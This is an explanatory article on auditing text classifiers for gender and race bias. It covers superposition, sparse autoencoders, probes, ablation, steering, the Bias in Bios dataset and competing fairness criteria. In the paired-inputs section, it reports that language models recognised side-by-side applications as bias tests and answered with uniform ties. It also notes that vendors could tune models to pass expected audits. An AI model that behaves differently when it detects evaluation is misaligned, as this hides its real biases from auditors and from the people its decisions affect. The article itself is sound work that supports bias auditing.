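# Auditing classifiers for gender and race bias when the signal shares neurons with legitimate features

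## How a gender or race signal comes to share neurons with legitimate features

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into categories, such as spam or not spam, urgent or routine, nurse or surgeon. Some classifiers sort text about people, including job applications and medical notes. Their decisions should not depend on certain characteristics of the person, such as gender and race, which are called protected attributes. Auditing a classifier for bias means checking whether its decisions depend on a protected attribute, removing that dependence where possible, and checking again.

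Withholding the protected attribute from a classifier is usually not enough to prevent bias, because other inputs carry the same information. A biography that never states its subject's gender may still mention a husband or a women's college. Such details are called proxies because they are statistically associated with the protected attribute without being the attribute itself. Neural networks make the problem harder because they turn text into long lists of numbers, and a single number can reflect both gender and professional vocabulary. An auditor who removes the gender signal then also damages the information about vocabulary. The main example from here on is a classifier that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography.

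### From a biography to a score

The builder of such a classifier now often starts from a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. The model converts each word of the biography into a list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer. The numbers at a given layer are called its activations, and there are often a few thousand per word. The builder averages them over the biography, or takes those of the last word, and trains a simple linear classifier on the result. For each occupation, the classifier multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the products. It then picks the occupation with the highest total.

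Each position in the list is, loosely speaking, a neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word for positions that the architecture singles out, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each one separately. Much of a language model has no such positions. One example is the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. You could rotate all its axes and adjust the surrounding weights without changing what the model computes. Because the axes are arbitrary, it makes little sense to look for "the gender neuron" there.

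A better unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations. If a biography contains gender markers with strength *a* and medical vocabulary with strength *b*, the activation vector is *a* times the gender direction plus *b* times the medical direction, plus whatever else is present. This model is an assumption that needs evidence, and An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) provided some for gender in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*. They took nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he", averaged each word's activations over 6,000 contexts, and extracted the main axis along which the pairs differ. In Llama-3.1-8B, a first name's position on that axis predicted the gender usually attached to the name with 75.2% accuracy, against 75.5% for the complete activation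 vector. In Mistral-7B the gap was larger, 67.8% against 74.0%, so a single direction sometimes captures most of the gender information but not all of it.

A feature's direction need not line up with a neuron's axis. When it doesn't, the neuron responds to several unrelated features, and researchers call it polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues write that neurons with a single clear meaning seem rare in large language models.

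### Superposition, and polysemantic neurons without it

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in networks small enough to inspect completely. Their model compresses a list of features *x* into fewer dimensions, *h = Wx*, then tries to recover the list as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W* is one feature's direction. When the model recovers feature *i*, it also picks up every other active feature *j* in proportion to the dot product of their directions (the sum of the products of matching coordinates). They call this effect "interference".

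With five features and two dimensions, how many features the trained network represented depended on how often they were active. When all were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was usually absent, it kept more of them, in directions that overlapped. Rare features seldom interfere because they seldom occur together, and the ReLU filters out small amounts of interference.

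Frequency also determined how much room a feature got. Five equally important and equally rare features settled into a regular pentagon. When the experimenters made one of them more frequent, the other four moved away from it. Pronouns mark gender in nearly every English biography, so gender is common in this data. If the same pattern holds, gender should overlap less with other features than an obscure surgical term does. That is a guess from a very small network, though, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what generalizes to real ones.

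It remains unclear how much of the behaviour of full-sized language models superposition explains. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) treats the toy networks as proof that superposition occurs in at least some situations, while Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list it among the core hypotheses in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Finding polysemantic neurons doesn't settle the question, because they have other causes. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the simplest: a network can have as many neurons as features, but feature directions that don't line up with the neurons. Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights can pull several features towards one neuron, even when the network has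 enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activations can then keep the features there.

How an auditor can remove a gender signal depends on why it shares neurons with legitimate features. Suppose a classifier has two neurons and two features, with gender along (0.6, 0.8) and medical vocabulary along (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons are polysemantic, so deleting either one damages both features. But the two directions are at right angles (their dot product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0), so subtracting everything along the gender direction leaves the medical vocabulary untouched. When there are more features than neurons, the directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so subtracting some features will also alter others.

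### Three tools for looking inside

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller model trained on the first model's activations to try to recover features that can't be identified from individual neurons. Its encoder converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, 16,000 for example, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each non-zero number by a learned direction and adds the results to rebuild the original vector. Training penalizes both poor reconstruction and the use of many directions at once. The learned directions form the dictionary, and an SAE feature is one direction together with its activation on a given input. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. Ideally each feature has a single meaning, but in real dictionaries this is often not the case.

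A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to test whether an attribute can be read from them. In ablation, the experimenter sets a neuron or an SAE feature to zero, or to its average value, runs the rest of the network as usual, and checks how the output changes. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but only an intervention such as ablation can show that the network uses it.

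Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, applied all three to race. They ran hospital discharge summaries through two of Google's gemma-2 language models and passed the activations through existing SAEs. They then trained a probe on the SAE features to predict whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mention race at all. The feature to which the probe gave the largest weight responded to references to African-American identity, and that single feature reached an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. (AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.)

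Ahsan and Wallace found that the passages that activated the feature most strongly included mentions of "African American". They also included preterm labour and gestational hypertension, which are comparatively common among Black patients, as well as cocaine, incarceration and gunshot wounds. An auditor who ablates this feature removes part of the signal for all of these. We can't tell from the passages alone whether the SAE failed to separate directions that are distinct in the language model, or whether the model learned the association from its training text.

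### Two neurons, three features

A small invented case shows what happens when someone deletes a neuron that several features share. A layer has two neurons and represents three features:

- explicit gender markers such as "she", along *g* = (1, 0)
- medical vocabulary, along *m* = (0.6, 0.8)
- a gender proxy, say mentions of a husband, along *p* = (−0.6, 0.8)

A biography that contains them with strengths *a*, *b* and *c* produces the activation *ag* + *bm* + *cp*, which works out as (*a* + 0.6*b* − 0.6*c*, 0.8*b* + 0.8*c*). Neuron 1 responds to all three features and neuron 2 to the last two. The classifier computes its score for "nurse" by reading along *m*, the legitimate feature, which means taking the dot product of the activation with *m*. The result is

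0.6*a* + *b* + 0.28*c*.

Gender leaks into this score, even though nobody gave it a weight, because *g* and *m* overlap by 0.6. The proxy leaks in because *p* and *m* overlap by 0.28.

Gender lies exactly along neuron 1, so deleting that neuron looks like the ideal repair. Afterwards the activation is (0, 0.8*b* + 0.8*c*) and the score is

0.64*b* + 0.64*c*.

The deletion removes the explicit gender direction, but it also weakens the legitimate signal by about a third and more than doubles the proxy's weight, from 0.28 to 0.64. Before the deletion, an input with only medical vocabulary produced (0.6, 0.8) and one with only the proxy produced (−0.6, 0.8), so the classifier could use neuron 1 to distinguish them. Now both produce (0, 0.8), so retraining the classifier on what remains cannot undo the damage.

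For example, two nurses' biographies might contain the same amount of medical vocabulary (*b* = 1). The woman's biography also contains gender markers and mentions a husband (*a* = 1, *c* = 1), and the man's contains neither (*a* = 0, *c* = 0).

| Intervention | Score | Woman | Man | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6*a* + *b* + 0.28*c* | 1.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Delete neuron 1 | 0.64*b* + 0.64*c* | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
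| Subtract *ag* exactly | *b* + 0.28*c* | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Subtract *ag* and *cp* exactly | *b* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Deleting the neuron shrinks the gap from 0.88 to 0.64 but increases it relative to the legitimate signal, from 88% of what medical vocabulary contributes to 100%. An auditor who looked only at the absolute gap could report this as progress. The last two rows require knowing *a* and *c* for each biography, which the two neurons don't reveal but a good dictionary of features would.

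### Overlap in the network, association in the data

A protected signal is entangled with a legitimate one when nobody can remove the first without changing the second. In the table, the entanglement arises entirely because three directions share a plane and therefore overlap. A perfect dictionary removes it, as the last row shows, and a wider layer might have prevented it.

The same network can also produce a gap because of differences in the data. If the male nurses in the sample write more about running a ward and less about treating patients, medical vocabulary might have strength 1 in the woman's biography and 0.7 in the man's. Subtracting gender and the proxy exactly, with a flawless dictionary, then leaves scores of 1.0 and 0.7. The remaining gap is in *b*, the feature the classifier is supposed to use. Any network that measures medical vocabulary accurately will reproduce this gap,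 and no dictionary can remove it, because a dictionary is meant to measure *b* correctly and *b* really does differ between the two groups.

The two sources are easy to confuse, partly because both can make a classifier's accuracy drop when an auditor removes gender. They also aren't independent, since associations in the data influence which directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on features that always occurred together. The networks placed these features at right angles when there was enough space and side by side when there was less. When there was least space, they merged the two features into a single direction for their sum and lost the difference between them. Even a perfect dictionary can't separate features that have merged. If gender and nursing vocabulary had merged in this way, the dictionary would contain one entry for both.

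Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, repeated the exercise with the statistics of real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding function words, recorded which of them occurred in each passage, and trained a small network to compress and reconstruct those records. The network often gave overlapping directions to words that occur together, and the overlap helped it reconstruct them. For example, "December" contributed to reconstructing "Christmas". In 81% of the validation passages that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better with its neighbours present than from the word alone. The pattern was strongest when compression was tight or when training penalized large weights, as language model training commonly does.

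Training can therefore actively favour overlap between associated features, not just tolerate it when the network lacks space. "She" and "nurse" occur together in ordinary text, so the same mechanism should push their directions together. This is an extrapolation, because Prieto and colleagues did not test gender and their network is far simpler than a language model.

An and colleagues found more direct evidence in language models. They gave four models sentences that state a person's occupation and compared the name's position on the gender axis before and after the occupation appeared. The occupation moved the name towards the gender of most people in that occupation's biographies. Gender-ambiguous names moved most; strongly male or female names moved less, except in OLMo-7B. An auditor who uses that axis to measure gender is therefore partly measuring occupation.

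### The biographies dataset and what deleting words left behind

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built the standard dataset for studying this, *Bias in Bios*. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation title. After removing duplicates, they had 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, with a median length of 72 words and punctuation marks. They inferred a binary gender from the pronouns and acknowledge that this erases people who fit neither category. The dataset is still widely used. For example, *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) trains its SAE on it and notes that one gender strongly dominates several of the professions.

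De-Arteaga and colleagues built three classifiers to predict a person's occupation from their biography, leaving out the first sentence because it states the occupation. The first classifier used a bag of words, which is a list of the words that occur in the text. The second averaged word embeddings, which are vectors that lie close together for words used in similar ways. The third was a recurrent neural network, which reads the biography word by word. They trained each classifier twice, once on the full text and once after deleting the person's first name and eleven gendered words: the forms of "he" and "she", plus "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms". For each occupation, they then compared how often each classifier correctly classified the women in it with how often it correctly classified the men.

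When the classifiers used the full text, the gaps between how often they recognized women and men followed each profession's existing gender imbalance. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set. The bag-of-words classifier recognized 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so only 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly identified were women. Across occupations, the correlation between the share of women and the gap in their favour was 0.85 for the bag of words, 0.86 for the averaged embeddings and 0.82 for the recurrent network.

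Part of this came directly from the gendered words. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped gendered words such as "she" and "he" in the test biographies, 5.5% of the bag-of-words model's predictions changed, as did 12.2% of the averaged-embedding model's and 4.6% of the recurrent network's. Training without the gendered words narrowed the gaps and barely reduced overall accuracy. But the gap stayed very large for some occupations, and the correlations fell only to 0.74, 0.71 and 0.74 for the three models.

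De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict gender from the edited biographies, to measure how much gender information remained. They used 42,000 biographies from 21 occupations, with equal numbers of women and men in each, so that occupation could not help predict gender. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that men and women may describe themselves differently or specialize differently within an occupation. They add that too many words correlate with gender for deleting them all to be feasible.

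The recurrent network gave some indication of which words carried gender information once pronouns were removed. It assigns each word an attention weight, which determines how much the word contributes to the summary the network uses to make its prediction. In the version trained to predict gender, the most heavily weighted words were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". When De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the two occupation classifiers, the one trained without pronouns put more weight on "women" in all 28 occupations. The other candidate words also gained weight, though "wife" and "husband" gained less. The classifier trained without pronouns also gave "women" some weight in occupations with little or no gap, so using gender information does not always produce unequal results. As Barez and colleagues recount, researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain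 what a network does, so these weights are better read as a list of possible influences than as proof that a word changed any decision.

The bag-of-words classifier has no hidden layer and gives every word its own coordinate, so superposition cannot occur. After the deletion, its gaps still correlated with the gender balance of the professions at 0.74, as closely as the recurrent network's did. For the bag-of-words classifier, the whole remaining gap comes from association in the data, and better methods of reading neurons could not remove it.

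De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a recurrent network on biographies with the gendered words removed, then tested it on biographies that still contained them. It put much more attention weight on "she" than the version trained with gendered words included. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the word embeddings, which were pretrained on ordinary web text and already placed "she" close to other words about women. Deleting "she" from the training biographies did not remove its direction from the embeddings, so a classifier trained on edited text would still respond to the word in an unedited biography.

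## Deciding what the audit must show and how to measure it

Asking whether a classifier is biased means asking three separate things, and one model can get a different answer on each:

- Do the activations contain the protected attribute in readable form?
- Does the classifier use it?
- Do outcomes differ between groups?

Two bias tests can give different results on the same classifier. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a bag-of-words classifier on biographies with names and pronouns removed. If an auditor swaps "she" for "he" in a biography and submits both versions, the pronouns are deleted before the classifier receives the text, so the inputs are identical and the test finds no bias. Yet the classifier correctly identifies the professions of women and men at different rates, and the differences follow the gender balance of the professions. An auditor who hasn't decided in advance which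 question matters could report either result.

### Readable is not the same as used

Linear probes address only the first question, and not always well. A probe can score highly by memorizing which words go with which label. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), the usual safeguard is a control task, in which researchers give each word a random label and measure how well the probe learns those labels. A gender probe can also rely on occupation, which is a reason to repeat the probe within each stratum (all examples that share one true task label).

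A successful gender probe is weak evidence of a problem, because a probe can also read gender from an untrained network. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) measured how far a probe could compress a list of gender labels using a model's activations. A higher score means gender is easier to read. The language model RoBERTa scored 4.12 after training on the biographies, and a copy with random weights scored 5.61. Presumably the pronouns leave a trace in any set of activations, trained or not.

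An auditor can't rely on ablating the direction that a probe finds, because the network may use a different one. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this with a probe for whether a statement is true. Ablating SAE features chosen partly for how they activate flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as ablating the features closest to the probe's direction.

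A failed probe doesn't show that a classifier ignores gender or race either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects and found that probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer activations, even though replacing those activations flipped the prediction. Something similar may happen with race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), interventions on a race direction changed simulated mortgage decisions, but a search of SAE features found none related to race.

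### A classifier that looks fair until someone retrains it

On the occupation task, Orgad and colleagues reduced gender bias in outcomes while gender remained about as readable as before. They trained RoBERTa on a reduced set of biographies with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The correlation between an occupation's share of women and the gap in women's favour fell from 0.76 to 0.32, the best outcome of any method they tried. The readability score for gender was 3.57, compared with 4.12 before, a difference that was not statistically significant.

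They then froze the language model and retrained only its last layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. The correlation returned to 0.70. In another run, they kept the language model frozen throughout and trained only the last layer, and balancing the data still reduced the correlation to 0.15. The last layer had learned not to rely on gender, although its input activations still contained it.

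Deleting gendered words, by contrast, cut readability to 1.70 but lowered the correlation only to 0.70, and retraining barely changed that.

If the builder ships the classifier unchanged, the outcome figures are the relevant result. If another team will reuse the activations for a new task, the readable gender signal is a risk even though the current classifier ignores most of it. A readable signal is harder to interpret without an outcome measure, because it doesn't show who is harmed. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a third of the gender-bias papers it reviewed reported only internal measures of this kind.

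### Measuring outcomes

The true-positive rate, or recall, for female surgeons is the share of them that the classifier labels as surgeons. The true-positive-rate gap for an occupation *y* is the difference between two such rates:

P(predicted *y* | woman, true label *y*) − P(predicted *y* | man, true label *y*).

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% for male surgeons and 60% for female surgeons. Among 200 surgeons, 170 men and 30 women, it correctly identifies 136 men and 18 women. The recall gap is 20 percentage points, and women fall from 15% of the surgeons to 11.7% (18 of 154) of those correctly identified. De-Arteaga and colleagues proved that the under-represented gender's share shrinks in this way whenever its recall is the lower of the two. Its new share is its old share times its recall, divided by the overall recall: 0.15 × 0.60 / 0.77 = 0.117.

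The loss accumulates if each round of screening selects only from people who passed the previous one. At the same two recall rates, women would make up 9.0% of those remaining after a second round and 6.9% after a third. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated this with a recall gap that widens as the share of women falls.

The gap doesn't count people whom the classifier wrongly labels as surgeons, so the audit must also report false-positive rates. Each occupation has its own gap, and the 28 gaps can be combined in different ways. Orgad and colleagues used both the sum of the absolute gaps and the correlation between the gaps and the share of women in each occupation. The correlation can be near 1 even when every gap is tiny, while a large sum doesn't show that the gaps follow a stereotype.

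Small samples also make these estimates imprecise. With only 30 women, a measured recall of 60% is compatible with a true recall of about 42% to 75%, and the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 19 points.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over all combinations of task label and protected attribute. With 28 occupations and two genders, there are 56 combinations, and the measure exposes low accuracy in any one of them that a good average could hide. But the lowest of 56 noisy estimates is partly low by chance. It can also be low for reasons other than bias, such as an occupation that the classifier recognizes poorly for women and men alike.

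Adding race multiplies the combinations. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that auditors can't skip them because a classifier can, on average, treat women and men equally and Black and white people equally, yet still treat Black women much worse. They also note that many of these subgroups contain too few people for reliable rates. One remedy weights each disparity by the size of the subgroup, but this gives the smallest subgroups the least weight.

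The third outcome measure is accuracy on a balanced set, in which every combination of occupation and gender has the same number of examples. Suppose 85% of surgeons are men and 90% of nurses are women, and a classifier labels every man a surgeon and every woman a nurse. On a natural sample with equal numbers of surgeons and nurses, it is right 87.5% of the time. On a balanced set it is right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Balanced accuracy doesn't show the gap between genders, however. It is 70% whether recall is 80% for one gender and 60% for the other, or 70% for both.

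### Paired inputs

The paired-input method comes from field experiments on hiring, in which researchers send employers applications that are identical except for a name that suggests race or gender. To test a classifier, the auditor submits both versions and compares the outputs. Any systematic difference must come from the name. The auditor, who chooses the names, doesn't need to know the correct decision or any real person's gender.

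When De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped gendered words, they also recorded which mistakes this corrected. The bag-of-words classifier recognized some female rappers only after the swap to male words, and it had originally labelled 14.7% of these as models. They caution that the test shows only what the classifier would predict for the same biography with different pronouns. If the person were a man, the biography might differ in many other ways.

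The choice of cue can reverse the result. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) tested Saul-7B, a language model trained on legal text, by having it decide whether to convict a defendant based on one quoted utterance. Conviction rates were 2.9 percentage points higher for utterances in African American English than for equivalents in mainstream white English. But when the prompt stated the speaker's race outright, they were 14.7 percentage points lower for Black defendants than for white ones.

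Names are a weak cue, and a chatbot may recognize the test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five current language models applications for jobs, loans and emergency care under 40 names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. When they showed a model identical applications side by side, it ranked them as tied every time, but it did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models usually described these side-by-side requests as fairness or bias tests, unprompted, so the ties provide no evidence about racial bias. In rankings that disguised the test, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic difference they measured.

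Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial disparities to check that their method could find them. It recovered a large disparity almost in full but could not reliably detect the smallest, so small biases remain possible. Results also depend on the setting. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that details about company culture and selective hiring brought back bias of up to 12% in models that had looked fair in simpler tests. List order can't affect a simple occupation classifier that reads one biography at a time, but the classifier can still pass a name test while responding to "husband".

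Steering is meant to test a model's dependence on an attribute without choosing a particular word to represent it. Cyberey and colleagues estimate a direction for gender or race, remove the input's existing component along it, and add the direction back in varying amounts. They measure the model's sensitivity as the slope of its output against the amount added. In a credit-scoring task, Llama-3.1-8B's outputs for female and male applicants were within 1 point of each other on paired inputs, but steering gave a sensitivity of about 5 points. When the researchers added stronger implicit gender cues to the text, the paired-input results moved towards the steering estimates, which suggests that the model did depend on gender in a way the original pairs missed.

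The size of the classifier's dependence on gender or race is less certain. For Saul-7B's conviction decisions, a race direction estimated from dialect gave a sensitivity of 19.7 points, while one estimated from texts written from different racial identities gave 4.6. Overlap with legitimate features adds to the uncertainty. If an estimated gender direction includes some nursing vocabulary, the slope overstates how much the classifier depends on gender. Cyberey and colleagues report little effect on other task variables in their tests, but an auditor would have to check this for each new classifier.

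### Two fairness targets that conflict

An auditor who has measured a difference still needs a standard to judge it by. Independence requires the output to be unrelated to the protected attribute, so the classifier must label equal shares of women and men as surgeons. Separation requires error rates to be equal across groups within each task label, so female and male surgeons must be equally likely to be labeled surgeons, and women and men who aren't surgeons must be equally likely to be mislabeled as surgeons.

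The case for independence is strongest when the labels are suspect. *Fairness in KI-Systemen* (2023), a German-language overview, recommends it where the true labels differ between groups because of discrimination. If past managers promoted men unfairly, a classifier that reproduces their decisions with equal error rates for men and women will repeat the unfairness. Auditors can also check independence without task labels. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) records the usual objection that independence ignores any real association between outcome and attribute. Grazioso and colleagues give the example of a disease that is more common in one sex, for which equal rates of diagnosis would make no medical sense.

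Separation allows such associations, since the score may correlate with the attribute to the extent that the target variable justifies it (Stanford course notes by Yan, Piech and colleagues, 2021). This puts a lot of trust in the target variable. That seems reasonable for the biographies, where the label is just the occupation that the page states, but it would be much less reasonable for a label such as "suitable candidate".

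When occupation and gender are associated, a useful yes-or-no classifier can't satisfy both. Let *t* be its recall and *f* its false-positive rate, each the same for women and men, as separation requires. If a share *p* of a group are surgeons, the classifier labels *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of the group as surgeons. The difference between the groups is then

(*t* − *f*)(*p*ₘ − *p*𝓌),

where *p*ₘ and *p*𝓌 are the shares of surgeons among men and women. This is zero only if the shares are equal or if *t* = *f*, which means that the classifier is no better at spotting surgeons than a random draw.

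If 170 of 1,000 men and 30 of 1,000 women are surgeons, a classifier with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate for both groups labels 15.3% of the men and 4.3% of the women as surgeons. To close that gap, it would have to miss more male surgeons or mislabel more women. Grazioso and colleagues show that a classifier with more than two labels can achieve both equal labelling rates and equal error rates, but only under very specific conditions.

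The same numbers fail a third standard, sufficiency, which requires a label to be equally reliable for both groups. About 89% of the men labelled as surgeons are surgeons, but only 55% of the women are. The conflict between separation and sufficiency was also at the center of the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a higher-risk label, and the developer replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates. Some researchers would drop separation altogether because of this conflict. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) calls it "fundamentally unhelpful".

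The choice of fairness criterion affects the repair as well as the audit's result. Removing every trace of gender from the activations makes the output independent of gender, so an auditor who plans to do this has in effect chosen independence. If the stated target is separation, this may remove more gender information than the target requires.

### Access and labels

The tests differ in how much of the system the auditor must see and which labels they require.

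| Test | Question it addresses | Access | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Readable? | Activations | Attribute |
| Ablation or steering | Used? | Weights, or a way to edit activations mid-run | Attribute, or texts that express it |
| Paired inputs | Used, for the cue that changes? | Outputs | None |
| True-positive-rate gap | Unequal outcomes? | Outputs | Task and attribute |
| Worst-group accuracy | Unequal outcomes? | Outputs | Task and attribute |
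| Balanced accuracy | Mostly whether a shortcut pays | Outputs | Task and attribute |

An outside auditor often sees only a model's outputs. Cyberey and colleagues point out that a vendor can then train the model to do well on the expected tests without fixing its underlying dependence on gender or race.

Attribute labels are often harder to get than access to the model. The gender labels for the biographies are based on pronouns that someone other than the subject may have chosen, since De-Arteaga and colleagues can't be sure that the subjects wrote the texts. English pronouns don't indicate race, so auditors often infer it from names. Vohra and Ravikiran caution that names also suggest social class, and that models may detect the racial signal in some names better than in others.

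Random labelling errors usually make a gap look smaller than it is. In the example of the 200 surgeons, if the auditor gets the gender of 10% of the women and 10% of the men wrong, the group labelled "women" contains 27 women and 17 men. Its recall is then 68% instead of 60%, and the measured gap falls from 20 points to 12. The minority group's recall is distorted most because mislabelled members of the larger group make up a large share of it. Errors that aren't random can distort the gap in either direction. If name-based labels identify only Black applicants with distinctive names, the audit measures how the classifier treats those applicants, which may differ from how it treats other Black applicants.

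Collecting accurate labels raises a legal question because European data protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin but, as Grazioso and colleagues note, not sex. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the EU AI Act by adding Article 4a, which exceptionally allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict re-use and access, keep the data from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

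The article extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, but does not oblige them to look for bias. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties could make it difficult to give race labels to an outside auditor. Neither the Act nor data protection law specifies how to measure bias, so whoever designs the audit has to choose between independence and separation.

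## Finding the protected signal inside the classifier

An auditor who has measured a gap between groups still has to find something to remove. It could be a neuron, a direction that combines many neurons, an SAE feature, or one of the larger components that write to the activations. Some search methods identify units that respond to gender, and others identify units that change the output. Both types of method can give misleading results when gender shares neurons with legitimate features.

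### Ranking single neurons

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrowed a method from medical statistics. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects their recovery. The aspirin is a mediator because part of the drug's effect on recovery passes through it. Vig and colleagues treated neurons in language models, mainly versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, as mediators between a prompt and the pronoun that follows it.

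In their example, the prompt is "The nurse said that". The model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a ratio of "he" to "she" of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find how much of this change passes through one neuron, they kept the original prompt but set that neuron to the value it has under the edited prompt. The resulting change in the ratio is the neuron's indirect effect. Repeating this for every neuron produces a list ranked by indirect effect.

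Vig and colleagues found that most of the effect was concentrated in a small part of the network, which is encouraging for attempts to remove it. But some components amplified each other's effects, so an auditor can't measure their combined effect by adding up their individual scores. Replacing "nurse" with "man" removes the occupation as well as changing the gender, so a neuron that responds to hospitals may change its value, shift the model's choice of pronoun, and rank high on a list of gender neurons.

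Shared neurons distort the ranking even when the edit is clean. In the earlier two-neuron example, the classifier scores "nurse" by projecting activations onto (0.6, 0.8), the direction that represents medical vocabulary. The female nurse's biography produces the activation (1.0, 1.6) and the male nurse's produces (0.6, 0.8), so her score is 0.88 higher.

Copying neuron 1's value from the woman's biography into the man's raises his score by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Copying neuron 2's value raises it by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Neuron 2 therefore ranks first, accounting for 73% of the gap, although explicit gender markers don't activate it. An auditor who deleted neuron 2 would leave the classifier's weight on those markers at 0.6 and cut its weight on medical vocabulary from 1 to 0.36.

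Sparse probing looks for neurons that predict gender, whether or not they affect the classifier's output. The auditor trains a linear probe limited to a few neurons, often those whose average activations differ most between women and men, and raises that limit until accuracy stops improving. This gives the auditor a short list of neurons and a measure of how much gender information they contain. In the example, neuron 2 would again come first, because it differs by 0.8 between the two nurses, while neuron 1 differs by 0.4.

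Sparse probing can also miss a signal that is spread thinly across many neurons. Suppose gender shifts the mean activation of each of 400 neurons by a tenth of a standard deviation, with independent noise in each. A probe on any one neuron would have an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance, while a probe on all 400 would reach 0.92.

### Probes and group means

An ordinary linear probe uses every neuron and returns a direction, so it can detect a signal spread thinly across many neurons. A simpler method is to subtract the average activations for men's biographies from the average for women's. The two methods can return quite different directions, and neither is necessarily the direction of the gender feature.

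The difference of means contains everything that differs between the groups. For the two nurses it is (0.4, 0.8), the sum of the gender markers' direction and the husband direction. It lies within about 10 degrees of the medical vocabulary direction, even though medical vocabulary is identical in the two biographies. Subtracting the component along it would remove nearly all of the legitimate signal. With real biographies, the difference also includes other features that vary between the groups, such as the specialties women and men write about. Comparing women and men within one occupation reduces that problem but can't eliminate it.

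A probe has a different weakness, because it learns whatever weights best predict gender, and some of those weights serve only to cancel other features. Without the husband feature, the example's activation is (*a* + 0.6*b*, 0.8*b*), where *a* is the strength of the gender markers and *b* that of medical vocabulary. Neuron 2 now contains no gender information, but the best way to recover *a* is to subtract 0.75 times neuron 2 from neuron 1, which cancels the medical vocabulary in neuron 1. An auditor who assumed that the probe's weights show where gender is stored would wrongly conclude that neuron 2 stores it.

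### SAE features

A sparse autoencoder lets the auditor search over features instead of neurons. With a perfect dictionary, the example's three features would have separate activations, and the auditor could copy each one on its own from one biography to the other. The auditor would then correctly attribute 0.60 of the 0.88 gap to gender markers, 0.28 to the husband feature and none to medical vocabulary.

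Real dictionaries fall short of this. Ahsan and Wallace's race feature mixed in other topics, and the search of the mortgage model found no race feature at all. Shan and Mueller (2025) could not use the existing SAEs for Meta's Llama models to extend *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, their study of gender and race stereotypes, because the features' estimated effects on the output were zero or too small to work with.

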